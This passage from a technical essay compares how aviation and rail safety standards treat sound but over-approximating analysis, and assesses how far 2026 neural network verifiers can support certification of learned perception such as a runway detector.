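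One premise of over-approximation is that someone has defined which direction of error is safe. This is easy for time and memory, because using more is worse. But the safe direction can differ between two uses of the same analysis. An over-approximating analyser may treat unreachable code as reachable, which only adds runs to examine when engineers are looking for overflows, but hides the code when they are trying to find unreachable code. DO-333 therefore calls for finding extraneous code by review or by an analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot explain that any formal tool precise enough to be practical would miss some of this code, and so would be unsound for this purpose.

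For the freight train's obstacle detector, reporting an obstacle is safer than missing one. The runway detector has no comparable safe direction, because a box too far to the left is no safer than one too far to the right. An analyser could still compute a set that contains every box the detector might draw, but the set proves nothing until someone defines which boxes are unacceptable for each image.

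Engineers can write such definitions as requirements in conventional software, but Moy and Ledinot observed in 2013 that the errors found in service still tend to be in the requirements. They also wrote that since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements.

The argument also assumes that the model covers everything that can happen in reality. DO-333 limits the assurance from a proof to what the formal model includes. To analyse the 200,000-line program, the Airbus engineers rewrote or removed some low-level functions and entered a range for every input. They replaced the sine function with one that could return anything between −1 and 1, which is certain to be conservative because every sine is in that range. An input range is not certain to be conservative, and neither is the processor model used to calculate a timing bound.

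The division alarm depended on one such entry, the engineers' declaration that the two inputs could change at any time. If they had declared the inputs constant between readings, Astrée would have used the result of the earlier check, derived a sum of at least 50 and raised no alarm. The analysis would have been sound for the model it was given, but the program could still have divided by zero. An engineer can check an entry like this against the hardware documentation, but no such document lists the images that a camera can record during a landing.

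Finally, engineers have to investigate every remaining alarm, because a true alarm can hide later faults from Astrée. If they wrongly dismiss a true alarm, the safety argument fails even though the tool is sound. Souyris and Delmas consider manual analysis of alarms slow and error-prone, so the Airbus engineers preferred to rerun a more precise analysis until the alarm disappeared. This is sound as long as they enter only true facts about the program's environment and hints that the tool checks.

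Their approach depends on having an analyser specialised for the program. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program could make the analysis so imprecise that the supplier has to adapt the tool. The developers had to improve Astrée to remove one remaining false alarm on a second Airbus program, which converts data between formats and is only marginally of the type that the tool was designed for.

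Resolving alarms also depends on code that an engineer can read. The Airbus engineers resolved the alarms in the table function by tracing the data back to a table whose entries they could inspect. The individual weights of a neural network have no specified purpose that an engineer could look up, so when a verifier returns "unknown", inspecting the weights is unlikely to show whether the fault is real.

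## How rail software standards treat over-approximation

Rail engineers began using the B method, which develops programs by mathematical proof, in the early 1990s (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, 2026). Airbus moved formal tools into its software teams about ten years later. Yet the rail standards have no counterpart to DO-333. They list techniques, grade each one for each integrity level, and leave the developer to justify its selection to an independent assessor.

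Rail software previously had two standards, EN 50128 for signalling and EN 50657 for software on board trains. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, replaced both with *Railway Applications* (2023), usually called EN 50716. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards, but developers may still treat software built to the older ones as compliant. The introduction to EN 50716 states that there is no known way to prove that a safety-related program of reasonable complexity is free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design.

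### Tables of techniques

EN 50716 has five software integrity levels: Basic Integrity, which is the lowest, and SIL 1 to 4. SIL 1 and 2 share one set of technique grades, and SIL 3 and 4 share another. Developers must use mandatory (M) techniques. If they omit a highly recommended (HR) technique, they must record why they used an alternative, and if they use a technique that is not recommended (NR), they must record why. Recommended (R) is weaker advice than HR, and a dash means there is no recommendation for or against the technique.

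| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods, as a form of modelling | – | HR | HR |
| Formal proof of components | – | R | HR |
| Static analysis of components | – | HR | HR |
| Dynamic analysis and testing of components | HR | HR | M |
| Formal proof of configuration data | – | – | HR |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR |

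CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques for checking components at SIL 3 and 4. Each combines testing and a measure of test coverage with either formal proof or static analysis, so formal proof is not required even at SIL 4. The assessor must accept an approved combination as valid and check only that the developer has applied it correctly. A developer may also justify a different set, even one with techniques that CENELEC's tables do not list, and the assessor then decides whether to accept it.

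Formal methods are also optional, because a developer can satisfy the modelling table with state diagrams or decision tables. EN 50128 listed formal methods in separate rows for requirements, architecture and design. The final draft of its 2011 edition, which Boulanger reproduces in *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, graded them R at SIL 1 and 2 and HR at SIL 3 and 4.

### No definition of soundness

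EN 50716 does not include soundness among the 44 terms it defines, but its description of formal methods comes close to defining it. The standard requires each step of a formal verification to follow from a rule of inference, so that a machine can check it. It describes the value of such methods as establishing a property that is true "for all possible inputs". An analysis that fits this description is sound for its model.

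To cope with very large numbers of states, however, the same entry suggests, among other methods, analysing models in which the ranges of variables are "drastically reduced". An engineer might model a train's speed with four values instead of 300. If each value stands for a band of speeds, the model can still cover everything the train does. If the engineer instead leaves out all speeds above 3 km/h, the model is an under-approximation, and a proof about it does not apply to a train at 100 km/h. DO-333 excludes the second model by requiring a conservative representation, but the entry in EN 50716 has no such requirement.

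The table for static analysis is even looser. It has four entries, which are control flow analysis, data flow analysis, software error effect analysis, and walkthroughs (meetings at which engineers read through the code) or design reviews. It doesn't list abstract interpretation. Data flow analysis looks for suspicious patterns, such as a variable that the program reads before writing to it, but the tool doesn't have to find every instance, so a sound analyser and an unsound bug-finder can both qualify.

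This leaves soundness to the assessor, who must be independent of the project team but may work for the same company. Assessors must look for evidence that the developer applied each technique properly and may ask for more verification. One assessor might ask whether an analyser can miss errors, while another might be satisfied once the team has cleared all the analyser's warnings.

### Tool classes

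An assessor who wants to pursue the question has firmer ground in the clause on tools, which sorts them by the harm that a fault in them could do:

- **T1** tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the executable code. The developer only has to select them sensibly.
- **T2** tools, such as static analysers, help with testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. At SIL 1 to 4 the developer must justify the choice of tool, identify how its output could be wrong, say how to avoid or handle such failures, and justify each new version.
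- **T3** tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the executable code. At SIL 1 to 4 they need everything that T2 tools need, plus evidence that the output meets its specification or that the developer will detect failures in it. This evidence can be a record of successful use, a validation of the tool, or a comparison with a second tool that works differently.

A T2 justification ought to deal with soundness, even though the standard does not use the word, because a missed error is the most obvious way for an analyser's output to be wrong. Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues point out in *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* that researchers have found bugs in verification tools and even in the theory behind them. They also warn about model checkers in "bug hunting" mode, which skip parts of the search to save time. They describe this as giving up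 completeness of the search. In the terms used here, it makes the analysis unsound, because the tool can report no fault when there is one.

A model checker that finds a fault gives a counterexample that engineers can test on the real system, but if it finds none, it typically gives no further evidence. Seisenberger and colleagues propose that in that case it should also produce a certificate, which a much simpler, formally verified program could check. This would resemble comparison with a second tool, which EN 50716 already accepts for T3 tools.

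| | Aviation | Rail (EN 50716) |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of a formal analysis | Required | Not defined |
| Completeness | Not required | Not required |
| Formal model | Must be conservative | No stated condition |
| Evidence for a verification tool | Qualification, at a level that depends on the tool's use and the software level | Written justification that covers possible wrong outputs |
| Testing alongside proof | Proof can replace some tests, but others on the target computer remain | Component testing is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 |

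### Proof on driverless metros

In the B method, engineers write a specification as a set of variables, an invariant (a statement about the variables that must always be true) and operations that change the variables. They prove that every operation preserves the invariant. Then they add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version agrees with the previous one, until a tool can translate the last version into code. The method is sound but incomplete in practice. If the automatic prover fails on a statement, the statement may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the prover. An engineer then has to guide the proof or change the design.

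The best-known example is line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998 with driverless trains as little as 85 seconds apart. The supplier developed its safety software in B and proved it against the specifications. In addition to these proofs, the operator, RATP, built 23 models and ran 5,000 tests on a real-time simulator. According to Boulanger, whose laboratory did this work, RATP made 400 safety remarks on the software specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety software, and the critical ones were removed before the final release. His figures do not show how many of the anomalies came from the specifications, which a proof takes as given.

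Engineers later used the B method for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport and for Paris line 1. Boulanger reports that in many applications proof replaced component tests and software integration tests, but not the overall tests. This seems to conflict with the mandatory component testing in EN 50716, although the standard lets developers reach their coverage targets during later tests of the whole program. Boulanger also asks how a developer can guarantee that the proven properties cover the whole model. DO-333 includes activities for this problem, but the rail tables contain no comparable procedure.

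Abstract interpretation has a narrower role, mostly in checking for errors that are undesirable in any program. *Applying Abstract Interpretation to Verify EN-50128 Software Safety Requirements* (Kästner and Ferdinand, 2016) recommends it for run-time errors, stack overflows, missed deadlines and data races, in which two tasks use the same data at once without coordination. Kästner and Ferdinand both work for AbsInt, which sells the abstract interpretation tool Astrée.

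They add that such errors can defeat the separation between programs of different criticality. Under EN 50716, a developer who combines SIL 4 and SIL 1 components must manage all of them as SIL 4 unless there is evidence that the less critical ones cannot interfere. A sound proof that a SIL 1 component never writes outside its own memory would supply part of that evidence.

### A false alarm in an interlocking

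An interlocking is the logic that prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a survey of 328 papers on formal methods in rail. About two fifths of the papers concern interlockings, and roughly half use model checking. The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states. An interlocking with 1,000 two-valued variables has about 10³⁰¹ combinations, so a checker often has to analyze a larger set of states that is easier to describe.

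A small example shows the effect. Two tracks merge at a set of points, the movable rails at a junction. Signal A controls the left track and signal B the right one, and the two must never be green together. At the start both are red. The interlocking has four rules:

- A may turn green only if the points are set to the left.
- B may turn green only if the points are set to the right.
- The points may move only if both signals are red.
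- Either signal may turn red at any time.

The checker uses induction. It assumes that the signals do not conflict now and tries to show that they cannot conflict after one more step. Six states satisfy the assumption, but only four of them can occur.

| State | Points | Signal A | Signal B | Can occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Red | Red | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Red | Red | Yes |
| 3 | Left | Green | Red | Yes |
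| 4 | Right | Red | Green | Yes |
| 5 | Right | Green | Red | No |
| 6 | Left | Red | Green | No |

In state 5 the points are set to the right, so the rules allow B to turn green while A is still green, and the checker raises an alarm. The alarm is false because A can turn green only when the points are set to the left, and the points cannot move until A is red again. State 6 causes the same false alarm with the signals and directions swapped.

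To remove both alarms, the engineer adds the invariant that if a signal is green, the points are set for its track. The checker has to prove this too. The invariant is true at the start, when both signals are red. No later step breaks it, because a signal can turn green only if the points are set for its track, the points can move only while both signals are red, and turning a signal red cannot violate it. States 5 and 6 violate the invariant, so the checker can discard them, and no single step from the other four states makes both signals green.

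Here the invariant leaves exactly the states that can occur. In a larger interlocking, some impossible states would usually remain, which is harmless as long as none of them leads to a conflict. Assuming the invariant without proving it would be dangerous, however. If maintenance staff can move the points by hand while a signal is green, state 5 can occur and the alarm is real.

### What the standards say about artificial intelligence

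The software architecture table in the 2011 draft of EN 50128 grades "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction" as not recommended (NR) at SIL 1 to 4. The entry is listed among techniques for recovering from faults while a program runs, so it covered software that corrects faults, not software that interprets camera images. EN 50716 renames the entry "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and keeps the grade. A developer may still use a technique graded NR, but has to record a rationale and convince the assessor.

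An informative annex, which gives guidance and sets no requirements, explains the difficulty. Engineers must develop the program that runs the model, and the algorithm that trains it, to the required SIL in the usual way. For the trained result, CENELEC lists four problems that it is not yet confident anyone can solve:

- making the training data sufficiently complete and accurate
- verifying the trained software
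- confirming that the model has learned the correct function
- coping with small changes to an image that completely change the model's answer

The annex goes too far in stating that static analysis cannot supplement testing because the structure of the trained software is not visible. Engineers can read every weight of a frozen network, and researchers have built sound analysers for such networks. The difficulty is how much those analysers can prove and whether what they prove is relevant to safety.

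CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to EN 50716, was open for comment until 26 June 2026. It adds guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. CENELEC (2026) explains in an outline of the amendment that the architecture table is primarily for safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. That would help a programmer who wants to use an AI coding assistant, but not the manufacturer of a learned obstacle detector.

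### Why a learned detector fits the tables badly

Even without the NR entry, a learned detector would have trouble meeting the requirements in the other tables. Traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, and developers must show that any part of the design they cannot trace to a requirement does not affect safety. They cannot trace individual weights to requirements, but the weights together determine whether the train detects a person on the track.

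The testing techniques rely on dividing the inputs into classes that the program treats alike, then testing each class and its boundaries. This is easy for a speed limit, but nobody knows where the boundaries lie among camera images. Code coverage is as uninformative here as it is in aviation, and a formal proof would need a written condition on the output, which nobody has.

If a developer classified the weights as application data, the settings that adapt approved software to a particular railway, nobody could check them against the installation, because a weight doesn't describe anything in it. EN 50716 does cover parameter values, such as how long a door waits before closing, and it highly recommends formal proof of the data at SIL 3 and 4. But engineers derive these values from the installation and can check them against it. On line 14, for example, they could check that the data linked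 all the track circuits correctly.

The "safety bag", which CENELEC recommends at SIL 1 to 4, suits a learned detector better. It is an independent monitor that keeps the main computer's actions safe, though not necessarily correct. The monitor's developers do not need to understand how the main program works, but they need another way to recognise an unsafe action.

### Two routes to the same position

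Aviation and rail both accept sound approximation. In aviation, this follows from an explicit rule in DO-333. Rail has no such rule, and an over-approximating analyser is acceptable there because it is a suitable technique that a developer can apply properly. An assessor could accept an unsound tool on the same grounds.

The rail approach makes it easier to introduce a new kind of evidence, because developers may justify techniques that are not in the tables. But it gives assessors less help in deciding whether that evidence is good enough.

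## Exact and approximate proofs about neural networks

Neural network verifiers are tools that prove properties of trained networks. Accepting sound but incomplete verifiers helps certify learned perception only if they can prove enough about a trained network.

A verifier takes a frozen network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and checks whether the output meets the condition for every input in the set. For a road sign classifier, the set might be every image in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 2 of 255 brightness steps, and the condition might be that the label stays "stop". This is an example of local robustness, the property that a model's output stays correct, or changes little, for all inputs within a defined distance of one given input. The verifier returns "safe", "unsafe" with a counterexample (an input that breaks the condition), or "unknown".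 The method is the same for other sets of inputs. For example, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) applies it to camera movements for a runway classifier.

### Units that switch on and off

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number z. It then outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise.

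If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, and a standard optimisation method could quickly find its largest output. But some units may be on for some inputs in the set and off for others, and each of these doubles the number of combinations. Ten such units give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations cannot occur, and a unit that stays on or off throughout the set adds none. Small input sets are easier than large ones because fewer units switch between on and off.

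Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, in this case by running the network on the proposed counterexample. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a, b and c can each be 0 or 1, and one condition of the puzzle is "a is 1, or b is 0, or c is 1". The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise, so the sum of such units counts the failed conditions. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the network needs a second output that detects them. This output can be the sum of x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) over all inputs x, because each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution if and only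 if some input makes both sums 0. An exact verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

This NP-completeness result is about the worst case, so a manufacturer cannot infer from it how hard its own network will be to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest whose tests include 100 random puzzles encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100 puzzles, and one of them, Bright, never took longer than 1.5 seconds.

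### A network with two units

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

We want to prove that y is at most 0.6. The output is simply the distance between x and 0.5, so its true maximum is 0.5 and the property holds. Interval arithmetic cannot show this:

- x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the first unit outputs between 0 and 0.5
- 0.5 − x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the second unit also outputs between 0 and 0.5
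- y lies in [0, 1]

The bound of 1 is above 0.6, so the answer is "unknown". As in the earlier calculation of x − x, the intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x and cannot both be on.

A linear relaxation keeps that connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.5·(z + 0.5), which meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval. For the first unit, z is x − 0.5, so the line is 0.5x. For the second, z is 0.5 − x, so the line is 0.5 − 0.5x. The two lines sum to 0.5 for every x, which proves the property.

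Splitting the input range at x = 0.5 also works, even with intervals. In the lower half, the first unit is always off and the second outputs at most 0.5. In the upper half, the second unit is always off and the first outputs at most 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 in both halves.

### From exact solvers to branch and bound

Exact solvers deal with every on/off combination that they cannot rule out. In mixed-integer programming, each unit gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the solver requires four things of its output h:

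- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a is 1, these inequalities force h to equal z, and when a is 0, they force h to be 0. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the same inequalities give the linear relaxation, which is much quicker to solve but only approximate.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine arithmetic with a search through logical choices. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in the same 2017 paper, first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the rule that connects each unit's input to its output. It then repairs the units that break the rule and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail.

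Bound propagation is an approximate method that carries bounds through the network layer by layer. It takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. The crudest version uses intervals. The tool PyRAT uses zonotopes, based on the same idea as the affine arithmetic that removed the false warning about x − x. CROWN and DeepPoly use straight lines, as in the relaxation above.

The choice of lines can decide whether a proof succeeds. For example, t = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) also has a true maximum of 0.5. Because the ReLU is subtracted, an upper bound on t needs a line below the ReLU, and any line s·(x − 0.5) with a slope s from 0 to 1 works. With s = 0 or s = 1, the bound on t is 1, but with s = ½ the x cancels and the bound is 0.5. α-CROWN searches for good slopes with the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that trains networks.

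Branch and bound starts with a quick approximate method and splits the problem wherever the answer is "unknown". Suppose we ask whether y in the two-unit network is at most 0.4. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5, which is too high to prove this, so the verifier splits at x = 0.5. In the lower half, y is exactly 0.5 − x, which is largest at x = 0. The verifier runs the network on that input and gets 0.5, which confirms that x = 0 is a counterexample.

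If each split fixes one unit as on or off, the network eventually becomes linear on every remaining piece. The method is therefore complete if it runs to the end, although that may take exponentially many pieces. If the user stops it early, the unfinished pieces count as "unknown" and the analysis is still sound.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance how good each manoeuvre is in each encounter and stored the results in tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table reduced by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space.

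There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. The five inputs are numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, not images. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the lowest score determines the advisory. Because each input has a physical meaning, Katz and colleagues could write ten properties that the networks should have. One is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict".

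The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP 2026 used 186 combinations of network and property, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 cases. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since most of the leading tools now use graphics processors.

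On the same benchmark, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that does not use splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. It searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN.

Exact methods can also be used after approximate ones. In an earlier ACAS Xu study that Christensen and colleagues describe, researchers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes, ran DeepPoly on all of them, and then used SMT solvers on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. Wherever the proof still failed, they stored the lookup table's answers as a "safety net".

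Calculating what share of the inputs in a region violate a property is harder than finding one violation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes an exact method for calculating this share, which took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. The paper also calls formal verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That may be a reasonable limit for SMT solvers, but the competition results contradict it for verification in general.

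### How far verifiers reach in 2026

The competition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it grew to 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 cases in total. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per case to an average of about 20 minutes on the largest network.

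The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 cases (94%), returning 1,982 "safe" verdicts and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of all cases came from one benchmark with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the remaining cases. The next table shows its results on seven benchmarks, including one from the smaller extended track.

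| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Average time limit | Cases | Safe | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft part lifetime | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
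| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace (extended track) | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 hour | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of weights does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every case on the largest network, but those cases range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. It failed to resolve more than a third of the cases on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Only one benchmark had inputs close in size to a camera image of three million numbers, and all six of its cases had counterexamples, so the results include no proof at that scale.

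One benchmark uses a cut-down version of the YOLO object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 cases. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object with enough confidence. A runway detector would also need the box to be in the right place, which this property does not cover.

### "Safe" verdicts that may be wrong

A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers do not know the correct answer in most cases, so they accept a "safe" verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Wrong "safe" verdicts are the errors that matter most for certification, but there is no published count of them because the organisers' list of errors does not separate them from missing or invalid counterexamples.

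Some of the errors can be identified as either invalid counterexamples or wrong "safe" verdicts. Agate has 955 errors, and its developer reports a bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The winner has one, on a case where nobody found a valid counterexample, so under the rules it must have lost those points for its own counterexample, not for a "safe" verdict. NeuralSAT's 94 errors could be of either kind. PyRAT and second-placed Vibecheck have none. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

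A lack of recorded errors is weak evidence that a tool is sound. A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, returned "safe" in all 200 vision transformer cases, including the 77 that the winner could not solve. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

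The competition also admits tools that are unsound by design. SobolBox's developer describes its "safe" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound" because they are based on sampling. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An applicant under DO-333 could not use either method as a formal analysis.

Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One uses logic puzzles with known answers, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to support a "safe" verdict with a checkable proof, similar to the certificates that Seisenberger and colleagues propose for model checkers.

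### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic can fail on the vehicle's computer because the computer rounds, and the effect of rounding depends on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give an example in double precision, a 64-bit number format. When results are rounded down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

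Such a sum equals 1 in the verifier's mathematics and 0 on the target computer, so an attacker can build it into a network as a switch. A rounding difference can also change an ordinary network's answer when two outputs are almost equal. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find inputs that showed two verifiers were unsound.

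Parallel processors make the problem harder because they may add numbers in a different order on each run. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies in this way. If the order is fixed and known, interval arithmetic that follows the same order and rounds outwards encloses the computed result. A manufacturer could therefore fix the order on the vehicle's computer and verify that version, though the network would run somewhat slower. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, is another option.

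Rounding also affected the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to be exactly inside the specified set. If its output violated the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result against another tool's "safe" verdict.

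### A network with a few hundred inputs

In April 2023, EASA and the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study on using formal methods for learning assurance. Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned actions showing that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. The study's example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft part from sensor readings over time. Maintenance staff could use the estimate to decide when to replace the part.

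Collins also supplied three networks for this task to the competition, where they form the aircraft part lifetime benchmark. They have 400 to 800 inputs, and engineers wrote three kinds of property for them:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
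- **If-then:** the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Seven tools solved all 62 cases. The 17 counterexamples also help the developers, because each is a specific input for which the network breaks a stated requirement.

Having few inputs gives the verifier less to search and lets engineers say what each input means and how the output should respond to it. The if-then properties come closest to conventional requirements because they cover whole ranges of operation. The other two kinds apply only around individual points, which the benchmark's script picks at random from the test data. A camera image has thousands of times as many inputs, and no engineer can write a monotonicity requirement for the brightness of a single pixel.

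### What faster verifiers could change

Verifiers have become much faster, mainly because tighter bounds make splitting unnecessary. Faster computers alone help less, because in the worst case a thousandfold increase in speed lets a verifier split only ten more units in the same time.

One VNN-COMP benchmark can be used to estimate how much a verifier with unlimited speed could prove. Its designer trained image classifiers with a method intended to make them provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below is the sum of the proved and undecided images, which is the most a perfect verifier could prove.

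| Images and permitted change per pixel | Correct label | Proved robust | Undecided | Perfect verifier, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |

In the first row, a perfect verifier would raise the proved share by at most 6.6 percentage points. For the remaining 27.4% of images, the network's label is already wrong or becomes wrong after a change of at most two brightness steps. No verifier can prove a false property, so reducing that share requires a better network. The networks are small classifiers on research datasets, and a runway detector would give different percentages, but the same limit would apply.

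Faster proofs would also let a manufacturer verify more images. At 10 seconds each, a million images would take one machine about 116 days, or a few dozen machines a few days. Each proof would still cover only images within a few brightness steps of one the manufacturer already had. On the next landing, the light, the runway surface and the aircraft's position will be slightly different, and the camera will almost certainly record an image that none of the million proofs covers.

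## What a proof about images leaves out

A manufacturer with a proof about its runway detector could argue for certification credit like this:

1. Aviation standards accept sound proofs about software, even if the analysis over-approximates.
2. A frozen network is software, and a verifier can analyse it soundly.
3. The verifier has proved that the detector is robust around 10,000 test images.
4. The authority should therefore accept the proof as evidence that the detector is safe.

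The premise about standards is true. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) attributes the success of formal methods in conventional software partly to their recognition by certification authorities. The premise about soundness is also true if the verifier accounts for rounding on the aircraft's computer, and the proof itself may be correct. But the conclusion follows only if robustness is the safety requirement and the 10,000 small sets of images contain everything the camera will record, and neither is true.

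Proofs about flight-control code rarely have this gap, because every program should be free of overflow and engineers can specify a range for each sensor that covers all its possible readings. For images, an exact verifier would give fewer "unknown" answers but prove the same property, so over-approximation doesn't cause the gap.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have lookup tables that give the correct answer for every discretised input. Christensen and colleagues propose checking the network against every entry. For those inputs, performance in testing and in use would then be identical. Closing the gap between testing and use this way requires such a table, which nobody has for camera images.

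### Robust, correct and safe

Three different properties are easy to confuse:

- **Local robustness:** the output stays the same for every image close to one given image.
- **Correctness over the ODD:** the output is right, within a stated tolerance, for every image the camera can record under the ODD's conditions.
- **Vehicle safety:** an aircraft that uses the output never gets into a dangerous state.

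*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines local robustness for classifiers without reference to the correct label. Under this definition, a classifier that outputs "runway" for every image is perfectly robust around all of them. Developers can avoid this by counting only images that the network labels correctly, but that requires a person to have labelled each one.

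A detector's output is a box, so robustness also needs a limit on how far the box may move. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It found that a small runway detector was unstable when the aircraft was far away. Geometry alone makes this measure stricter at long range, where boxes are smaller. If a box 7 pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, the score falls to 75%, but for a box 140 pixels wide it falls only to 98.6%.

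A network's accuracy on individual images is also an imperfect guide to the vehicle's safety. One wrong box among the 800 or so in an approach may do no harm, while a small error in the same direction in every image could steer the aircraft off course. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that errors of more than two pixels in the runway's corners can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. The effect on the landing depends on the autopilot and the aircraft's dynamics. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) notes that verifiers can check only simple properties of a network's inputs and outputs, and that engineers lack a mathematical model of how the aircraft's position determines the image.

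### The space between 10,000 images

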